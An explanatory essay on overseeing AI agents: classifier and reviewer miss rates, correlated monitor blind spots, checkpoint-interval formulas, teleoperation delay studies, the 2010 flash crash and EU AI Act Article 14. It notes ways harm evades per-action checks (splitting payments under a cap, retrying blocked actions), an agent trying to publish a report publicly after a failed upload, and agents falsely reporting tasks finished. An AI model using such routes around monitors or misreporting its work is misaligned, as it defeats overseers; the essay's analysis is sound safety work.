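Recognizing a dangerous command is also easier than recognizing a wrong answer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 code changes written by AI agents. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

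| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort made the reviews better and more expensive, but even the best setting accepted almost half the wrong changes. In 32 of the 55 cases, the stricter standard may have failed changes for lacking behavior that the original request did not require, so some of the acceptances may have been reasonable.

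### What a check costs in time

Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (*Reinforced Agent*, 2026) timed agents with and without a second model that reviewed each tool call before it ran. If the reviewer found an error, the agent revised the call, up to five times.

| | Without reviewer | With reviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, mean | 1.27 s | 7.87 s | 6.2 |
| Single call, median | 0.79 s | 4.44 s | 5.6 |
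| Single call, 95th percentile | 3.53 s | 22.1 s | 6.3 |
| Multi-step episode, mean | 158.7 s | 384.3 s | 2.4 |
| Multi-step episode, median | 116.2 s | 259.0 s | 2.2 |
| Multi-step episode, 95th percentile | 469.1 s | 988.0 s | 2.1 |

An episode had about 40 turns, so the reviewer added five to six seconds per turn, slightly less than it added to a single call. The ratio is lower because each turn took longer without a reviewer.

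Both the agent and the reviewer in these timings were GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current systems may be faster. If a full review adds 6.6 seconds but only 8.5 percent of actions need one, a quick filter reduces the average delay to about 0.6 seconds plus the time the filter takes.

These seconds slow the work, but unlike a delay in correction, they don't give an error time to grow. The action doesn't happen until the check finishes, so any error it would cause hasn't occurred yet.

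When a check slows people's work, they may switch it off, and then even a thorough check catches nothing. According to Anthropic, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

A reviewer can also reject good work. Ta and colleagues found that theirs often marked tool calls as incomplete because they lacked results, although the calls had not run yet. A new instruction reduced the share of cases with unnecessary rounds of review from about 23 to 8 percent. On the multi-step tasks, the reviewer raised the average success rate from 48.7 to 55.8 percent, but all of the gain came from telecom tasks, and success on airline and retail tasks fell slightly.

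### Shared blind spots

The inner ear and the eyes sense different things, so they seldom make the same mistake. But an AI agent and its automatic check may both be language models with similar training. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) notes that models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose each of three checks misses 10 percent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of harmful actions get past all three. But if every model misses the same 8 percent of harmful actions for the same reason, at least 8 percent will get through no matter how many such checks are added.

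Using different models does not help much if they all rely on the same evidence. If three models check a payment by reading the same forged invoice, all three may approve the payment. Checking the payment against the supplier's contract would add more protection than having a fourth model read the invoice.

People may have some of the same blind spots as the classifier. In the 1,053-person experiment, testers blocked about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Adding one of these testers behind the classifier would therefore have caught only six of its 116 misses, instead of the roughly 16 expected if people's misses were independent of the classifier's. If the study used only a few different commands, one or two difficult ones could explain this overlap.

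Shared training data could be another cause. Shen and colleagues found an association between how well Claude Opus 5.5 remembered a project's official fix and how often it accepted a wrong one. The model may have judged some changes partly from memory rather than against the request.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends several layers of monitoring that ideally fail independently, and proposes that one of them read the agent's written reasoning. Claude Code's classifier ignores that reasoning, so it could stop a harmful action even if the agent had concealed its purpose, while a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch a harmful plan made of harmless-looking actions.

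### Harm that builds up across many actions

An automatic check usually evaluates one action at a time, but harm can build up from actions that each look acceptable. If a check blocks any payment over $1,000, an agent can still make 50 payments of $900, or $45,000 in all. A limit on the running total would prevent this, but such limits only cover quantities that someone thought to track.

Claude Code's classifier receives the earlier actions in a session, which should help it notice some patterns. When an agent delegates part of a task to another agent, the classifier also reviews everything the second agent did before returning its results. But edits to project files skip the classifier, so it will not stop a fault that develops through many small edits.

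Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a harmful action gets through. If the classifier misses 17 percent of harmful actions and attempts are independent, an agent that tries three versions of a harmful action has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through. With ten attempts, the chance is 84 percent. Handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row limits the number of attempts.

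A slow overseer has an advantage because someone who reviews a week of work can notice a trend that isn't visible in any single action. To do this, they have to look beyond the actions that the classifier flagged, because reading only its alerts will never show them what it missed. Similarly, the rider in the biking task watches the trail directly instead of relying on a reflex to detect a bend.

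### Should people give up fast oversight?

In one AI safety argument, human oversight is either fast or slow. Fast oversight takes seconds or minutes and includes watching an agent's output and deciding whether to block an action. Slow oversight takes days or weeks and includes investigating suspicious behavior, running experiments on the model, consulting the people affected, and deciding whether to withdraw the model or change its training.

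This argument relies on weak trusted models, which developers believe are not capable enough to deceive them in dangerous ways. Such a model can probably do any task that a person can do in a few minutes. If so, it can take over fast oversight, and people can concentrate on slow oversight.

The 1,053-person experiment supports this premise for one narrow task. But a check also has to work when someone is trying to defeat it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12 percent of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the rate fell to 7 percent, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the figures do not predict how often the classifier fails in normal use.

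The argument has exceptions for decisions that are important and rare enough to justify a person's time, and for fields where weak models are not reliable enough. In these cases, people may need signals they can take in faster than text. For example, software could color each word of an agent's output by how strongly measurements of the model's internal activity suggest deception.

Someone or something must still recognize an important decision in time to call a person. A fixed rule can do this for actions that people have thought of in advance. For other actions, the overseer depends on the fast check, which might miss them.

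The classifier's mistakes suggest another exception. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy a set of changes has not agreed to let it overwrite a shared history. The user knows what they meant, so it makes sense to ask them even when the decision is quick.

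Mitchell and colleagues argue instead that people need to supervise agents while they work, because developers design agents to be so flexible that nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure beforehand, and because reviewing only the final output misses errors. The first reason also applies to automatic checks, since nobody can test a classifier against every possible failure. But it does not show that a person would do better, and the testers' approval of 86 percent of dangerous commands suggests that a person often would not on routine prompts. The case for handing fast oversight to automatic checks is therefore strongest for recognizable dangers, such as deleting data or sending it outside an organization.

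### The five-second pause of 2010

Sometimes a fast layer only has to stop the error from growing until a slower layer can correct it.

During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the price of the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell 5 percent within four and a half minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. One seller's computer program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while others were also trying to sell.

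At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-Mini traded, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony for CME. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

The regulators' report concluded that a pause can give people time to rethink their strategies and give trading programs time to reset. When the report appeared, US stock exchanges were already testing similar pauses for individual shares. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require such safeguards in all markets.

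The safeguard could pause trading without identifying why the price was falling, because a mistaken pause would have lasted only five seconds. But one recovery after a pause does not prove that the pause caused it. Five seconds also gives a person little time to reconsider, so trading programs may have accounted for much of the early response.

The pause also did not end the original selling program, which kept running until 2:51, or prevent a separate shortage of buyers for individual shares, which began at about the time the futures market paused. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators later said the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

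An AI agent can usually stay paused much longer than a market can. If the pause ends before the reviewer has decided what to do, the error can start growing again.

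## What should people decide in advance, and how often should the agent stop for them?

Before an agent starts, an overseer who is too slow to correct it in time can still set its goal, approve its plan, choose which accounts and tools it may use, and limit what it spends or changes. These decisions are feedforward oversight, because they take effect without anyone having to see what the agent did. Anthropic estimated in early 2026 that 80 percent of tool calls on its developer interface came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

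### Writing the terms before the agent acts

In the philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that checking every action defeats the purpose of delegating to an agent, while reviewing the overall pattern afterward comes too late to prevent harm from building up. They propose adding "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person writes down the conditions under which the agent may act, lets it act, inspects what it did and revises the conditions for the next round.

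Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's email and calendar. The written conditions, which they call a normative agenda, have four kinds of content. The last column gives examples of how she might fill them in.

| Content | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep the calendar workable, but put students ahead of journalists |
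| Authorization boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and people are off limits | Do not forward unpublished manuscripts |
| Considerations | Values and commitments for cases that the rules leave open | A supervisor owes her students time |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand control back to the person | Ask before answering anything that looks like a complaint |

Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot, a minor topic or an unfamiliar sender. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have filled the calendar, so the agent turns away mostly students. The research leader would object to this pattern but couldn't see it from any single refusal.

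An escalation trigger can depend on a pattern of decisions as well as a single event. Suppose she would decline one student request in five herself, and the agent must hand the calendar back if it declines at least five of the next ten. If the decisions are independent, an agent that shared her priorities would set off this trigger by chance about 3 percent of the time, while an agent that declined 60 percent of requests would set it off 83 percent of the time.

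The agenda leaves the agent free to vary whatever does not affect the goal, as in the minimal intervention principle. Baum and colleagues expect the first version to be incomplete, because people often discover what they want only when they see a result they dislike. For example, the research leader may never have written down that students come first, and may learn from the week's refusals that she had assumed it.

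Inspection and revision turn this into slow feedback control, so delay can cause problems here too. If her next inspection covers decisions the agent made before her last revision, she may correct the same problem twice. Baum and colleagues therefore require revisions to reach the agent soon enough for the next inspection to show their effects. They also require an agenda that can express reasons and exceptions, and that a person can realistically compare with the agent's record.

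### Objections to anticipatory oversight

A written agenda and a regular inspection schedule can create an illusion of control, because an organization may fill in the documents to satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept that their framework cannot prevent this but argue that it makes the pretense easier to recognize. A real agenda includes reasons, not just a flat checklist, and a real inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. These differences help only if someone with no stake in the paperwork examines it.

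Another objection is that whether the agenda covers the situations that later arise depends partly on luck, so the person who wrote it may seem to be at fault merely for being unlucky. Baum and colleagues reply by separating answerability from blame. If a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen, the research leader still owes the people affected an explanation, because guarding against leaks was part of her role. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the agent failed to follow an adequate agenda, the agent's provider must also answer for the harm. This reply settles who has to explain a failure, but it does not make failures less likely or less severe.

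The method also takes a lot of time and attention. An employer has to give overseers time to inspect and revise, and the people an agent affects need both a recognized right to object and the resources to do so. Baum and colleagues say their framework depends on these conditions but cannot provide them. Their analysis covers a single person overseeing one or more agents, not groups of overseers or agents that negotiate with one another. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes agents that hand parts of a task to other agents working in parallel, which makes the work harder for even a single overseer to follow and steer.

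Baum and colleagues did not test their proposal. They say people should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet its requirements rather than relax the requirements, and they doubt that current agents meet them. One of their reasons is a study of deployed agents in which some reported finishing a task they had not finished.

### Do people look harder at plans?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action. This suggests that people pay closer attention to plans. A plan usually appears once, before the work begins, and describes what the agent intends to do. Permission prompts may appear dozens of times in a session, and each may show only a technical command. A plan is also easy to change, because there is no finished work to throw away.

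The difference does not show that people judge plans well. Plans may give them more to disagree with, since a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Suppose 20 of 100 plans contain a serious flaw. A careful user might reject all 20, plus 19 sound ones as a matter of taste. A user who rejected 39 plans at random would have the same rejection rate but catch only about eight of the flawed ones. The experiment with 1,053 testers cannot settle this, because the planted items were dangerous commands rather than flawed plans.

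People are often less careful with standing permissions. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because such a program can delete files or send data. A rule like this takes a moment to write and still applies after the work has changed. Anthropic's auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on.

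Limits can be more robust than permissions. Anthropic designed the automatic check in auto mode never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Anyone who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own prohibitions.

### What nobody foresaw

Feedforward control cannot respond to a disturbance that nobody foresaw. An agent that follows fixed instructions to the end of a job without correction has the same minimum error as a controller whose delay is about as long as the job.

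In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. The instruction to share the report was harmless as long as the upload worked, but it did not cover what to do if the upload failed.

A limit that names the harm to avoid can cover causes nobody foresaw. A rule against publishing anything outside the company would have covered this case, even if its author had never imagined a failed upload. But someone still has to think of the harm in advance. To catch harms nobody thought of, a person has to see what the agent has done, and they can do that best while the agent is stopped.

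### Move and wait

In the 1960s, engineers wanted people on Earth to operate machines on the moon, where a command and the picture of its result take about 2.6 seconds to make the round trip. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how much delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds slowed operators in the simple task of grasping a small block. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied more complex tasks and found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made a movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next.

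*Effects of Time Delay in the Visual Feedback Loop* (Leslie, 1966) reports that Ferrell used delays of 0.3, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and that eight of the nine operators discovered the strategy independently. Operators can instead move slowly without stopping, but then they must remember every movement they made during the last delay and add it to the old picture, as a forward model does. When they lost track, they corrected errors that were not there. They also found moving slowly more frustrating.

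Move-and-wait preserves accuracy but takes longer. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give the total time for a task as

t = t_r + (sum of t_m + t_w over all moves) + N·(t_r + t_d) + t_g + t_d

N is the number of moves, t_m is how long each move lasts, and t_w is the wait after it, counted separately from the delay. t_r is the reaction time, t_g is the time to grasp the object, and t_d is the delay. The delay appears N + 1 times, so the total time rises linearly with it. In a task with eight moves, each extra second of delay adds nine seconds.

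The number of moves depends on the task's difficulty, which Ferrell measured as the logarithm of the ratio of distance to permitted error. Finer work needs more moves and therefore more waits. Ferrell could accurately predict the completion time from how operators performed with no delay.

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested this with a more versatile mechanical arm and a delay of 3.5 seconds. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long. Completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, by slightly more than 3.5 seconds per wait. Final positioning, which needed the most precision, was affected most. Without the delay, people had judged depth by moving the object quickly back and forth around its destination, but the delay made this impossible.

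Black also noticed that people's hands drifted while they waited, and recommended a brake to hold the arm in place. A paused AI agent may need something similar, to keep other programs from changing its files during a review.

### When the task will not wait

Move-and-wait depends on the operator setting the pace. In an experiment that Leslie describes, people had to steer a remote vehicle at 2.7 feet per second, and a two-second delay cut the share of time they stayed on course from 98 to 25 percent. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people guided a robot along a path. With delays above 1.5 seconds, they began to pause between movements, which kept them accurate but slowed them down. When the researchers imposed a pace, accuracy fell substantially, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

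The delay at which people start to pause depends on the task. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants switched to move-and-wait at delays of only 200 and 300 milliseconds.

Prediction reduces the need to wait for feedback. Leslie describes a display that showed drivers of a simulated lunar vehicle where the vehicle would be one delay later, given the commands they had already sent. On courses where they could drive no faster than 2 miles per hour without the display, they could drive at nearly 5 with it. The designers knew how the vehicle would respond to each command, but people rarely know this about an AI agent.

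Another remedy is to have each instruction cover more of the task. Farajiparvar and colleagues trace this idea, called supervisory control, to Ferrell and Sheridan. The person sends an instruction such as "close the gripper", and a computer beside the machine carries it out using its own sensors, which are not delayed. How often the person waits then depends on how many instructions they send, not on how many movements the machine makes.

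McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, let three people hand over the most precise parts of a simulated task, such as picking up a block or finding the hole it belonged in, to automatic routines that they could switch off at any time. The results suggested that supervision has advantages when a task is hard to control directly. McCandlish also wrote that an ideal remote machine would ask for further instructions if it could not carry out an order.

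An AI agent takes this approach much further, because a single instruction may set off hundreds of actions. This leaves very few waits, but the agent can make large errors between them.

### How often should the agent stop?

Suppose an agent does a job in 600 steps of two seconds each and stops for five minutes at every review. The table shows the total time and how much an error that grows by 1 percent per step can grow before a person sees it.

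| Reviews | Total time | Growth of an early error before review |
|---|---|---|
| One at the end | 25 minutes | About 390 times |
| Every 60 steps | 70 minutes | 1.8 times |
| Every 10 steps | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1.1 times |

Increasing the number of reviews from one to ten takes 45 more minutes and removes nearly all the growth in errors. Increasing it further to 60 takes more than four additional hours and gains very little. If errors did not grow, early reviews would be worth less, but they would still keep the agent from building on a mistake.

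Assuming five minutes for every review favors the single review at the end, because it allows only half a second for each step, compared with 30 seconds when the agent stops every ten steps. Suppose instead that a review takes one minute to begin and two seconds for each step. The task then takes 41 minutes with one review, 50 with ten, and 100 with a review every ten steps. Going from one review to ten adds only nine minutes because the person reads the same amount of work either way.

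The agent could also keep working during a review. It completes 150 steps in the five minutes a review takes, so a person could review each block of 150 while the agent does the next. The job would take 25 minutes, the same as with one review at the end, but an early error would grow by a factor of about 20 instead of 390. If the agent stopped for each of the four reviews, the factor would be 4.4 and the job would take 40 minutes. Working during reviews saves those 15 minutes, but errors grow larger and leave more work to redo when the person finds one. This approach is unsuitable if the next block includes irreversible steps.

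A simple formula gives a sensible interval when the damage from an error accumulates steadily. Let c be the time that one stop takes, ε the chance of an error at each step, and h the repair time that an error adds with every step until someone finds it. With n steps between reviews, an error waits n/2 steps on average, so the cost per step is

c/n + ε·h·n/2

The first term falls as reviews become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when

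n = √(2c / (ε·h))

If a stop takes five minutes, the agent makes one error in 500 steps, and each step after an error adds 20 seconds of repairs, the best interval between reviews is about 122 steps. Over 600 steps, reviews and repairs then take about 49 minutes, compared with 125 minutes with one review at the end and 302 minutes with a review every ten steps. If errors become four times as common, the interval should halve. It should also be shorter if damage compounds, because the formula assumes that each step adds the same repair time.

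### Stopping when it matters

Fixed checkpoints ignore what the agent is about to do. With a stop every 60 steps, an agent that sends a damaging email at step 31 has 29 more steps to go before anyone looks. A trigger can stop it before the email. The stop is worthwhile if

p·q·H > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer would notice, H is the time it would take to repair the harm, and c is again the time for the stop.

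If an email to a customer has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong one would take ten hours to put right, a perfect reviewer who spends five minutes checking it saves 12 minutes on average. If the reviewer catches only 17 percent of such errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands early in their sessions, the average saving is about two minutes, which is less than the review takes. For a draft that takes two minutes to fix, even a perfect reviewer would save less than three seconds. Stops should therefore be rare enough for people to take them seriously, and reserved for actions where a mistake would do serious harm or take a long time to fix.

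Similar reasoning applies to whether a person should take over the work completely. The person first has to spend a fixed amount of time learning what the agent has done, while the benefit of taking over depends on how much work remains. If catching up takes 15 minutes and the person would avoid 20 minutes of repairs for every hour of work, taking over saves time only if more than 45 minutes of work remains. Someone who waits to see whether a struggling agent recovers may wait until too little work is left to justify taking over. Handing control back also takes time, so a brief improvement is not a good enough reason to do it.

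An agent can also decide when to stop. In Anthropic's data from February 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Besides offering choices and seeking approval, it stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent of stops), to clarify vague requests (13 percent) and to ask for missing passwords or access (12 percent). Many of these stops concern things that only the user can supply, and an outside monitor might not know they were missing.

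Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as a planning mode may also affect how often it stops. Asking more often on hard tasks does not show that the agent asks often enough. If serious mistakes are ten times as common on those tasks, an agent that asks twice as often may still make most of them without asking. A better test would compare the mistakes an agent makes after asking with those it makes without asking.

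Fixed checkpoints are still useful because triggers that rely on the agent to request help fail when it is confidently wrong. A checkpoint every 60 steps happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem. An overseer could use triggers for irreversible and expensive actions, and a few fixed checkpoints to look for errors that set off no trigger.

### Will people pay for the wait?

Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors do not wait. In the checkpoint example, a company that reviews every ten steps spends more than five hours on a job that a rival finishes in 25 minutes. If customers cannot see the difference in care, the company may feel it has to cut its reviews.

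Some evidence of this pressure comes from Anthropic, which reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass them altogether. Among business customers, users of auto mode submitted about 25 percent more code changes than others. They chose the mode, so they may already have been more productive, but the figure would still give managers a reason to interrupt agents less.

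The opposing case is that people can supervise agents well without slowing them much. The same users who approved almost every prompt rejected more than a third of plans, so they are evidently willing to spend time on some decisions. Companies also arrange the work so that nobody has to wait. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, research agents work overnight and have finished changes ready for review in the morning. At Adobe, engineers review completed changes to pricing and promotional pages. These reviews take staff time but hardly slow the agents. Less intervention does not necessarily mean worse results, either. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

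These examples come from a company that sells the agents, and nearly all concern software, where people can usually test and reverse a change before it does harm. They show that businesses will pay for a review at the end, but not that they will pay for stops in the middle of a job when errors grow quickly.

A company that bears all the harm from its agent's mistakes has a reason to choose the review interval that minimizes the total cost. If it bears only a quarter of the harm and outsiders bear the rest, the same formula gives an interval of 245 steps instead of 122, so the company would review half as often. Competition makes this worse, but a company without competitors would have the same incentive. Liability or regulation could make companies take the rest of the harm into account.

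### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so it applies to an agent only if the Act classifies that agent as high-risk. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

According to Baum and colleagues, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

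Providers must design their systems to make this possible, and Article 26 requires the organizations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Baum and colleagues argue that writing and revising an agenda fits these duties. They leave open whether an agent without such an agenda would break the law, and expect the answer to depend on the case. They also leave open whether writing one might modify the system so substantially that the organization takes on the provider's duties.

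Article 14 sets no maximum delay and no number of checkpoints. A stop button can satisfy part of it even if nobody is watching closely enough to press the button in time, but a regulator would have grounds to object because the article also requires oversight to be effective.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of those systems. Organizations therefore need to check which date applies to their type of system.
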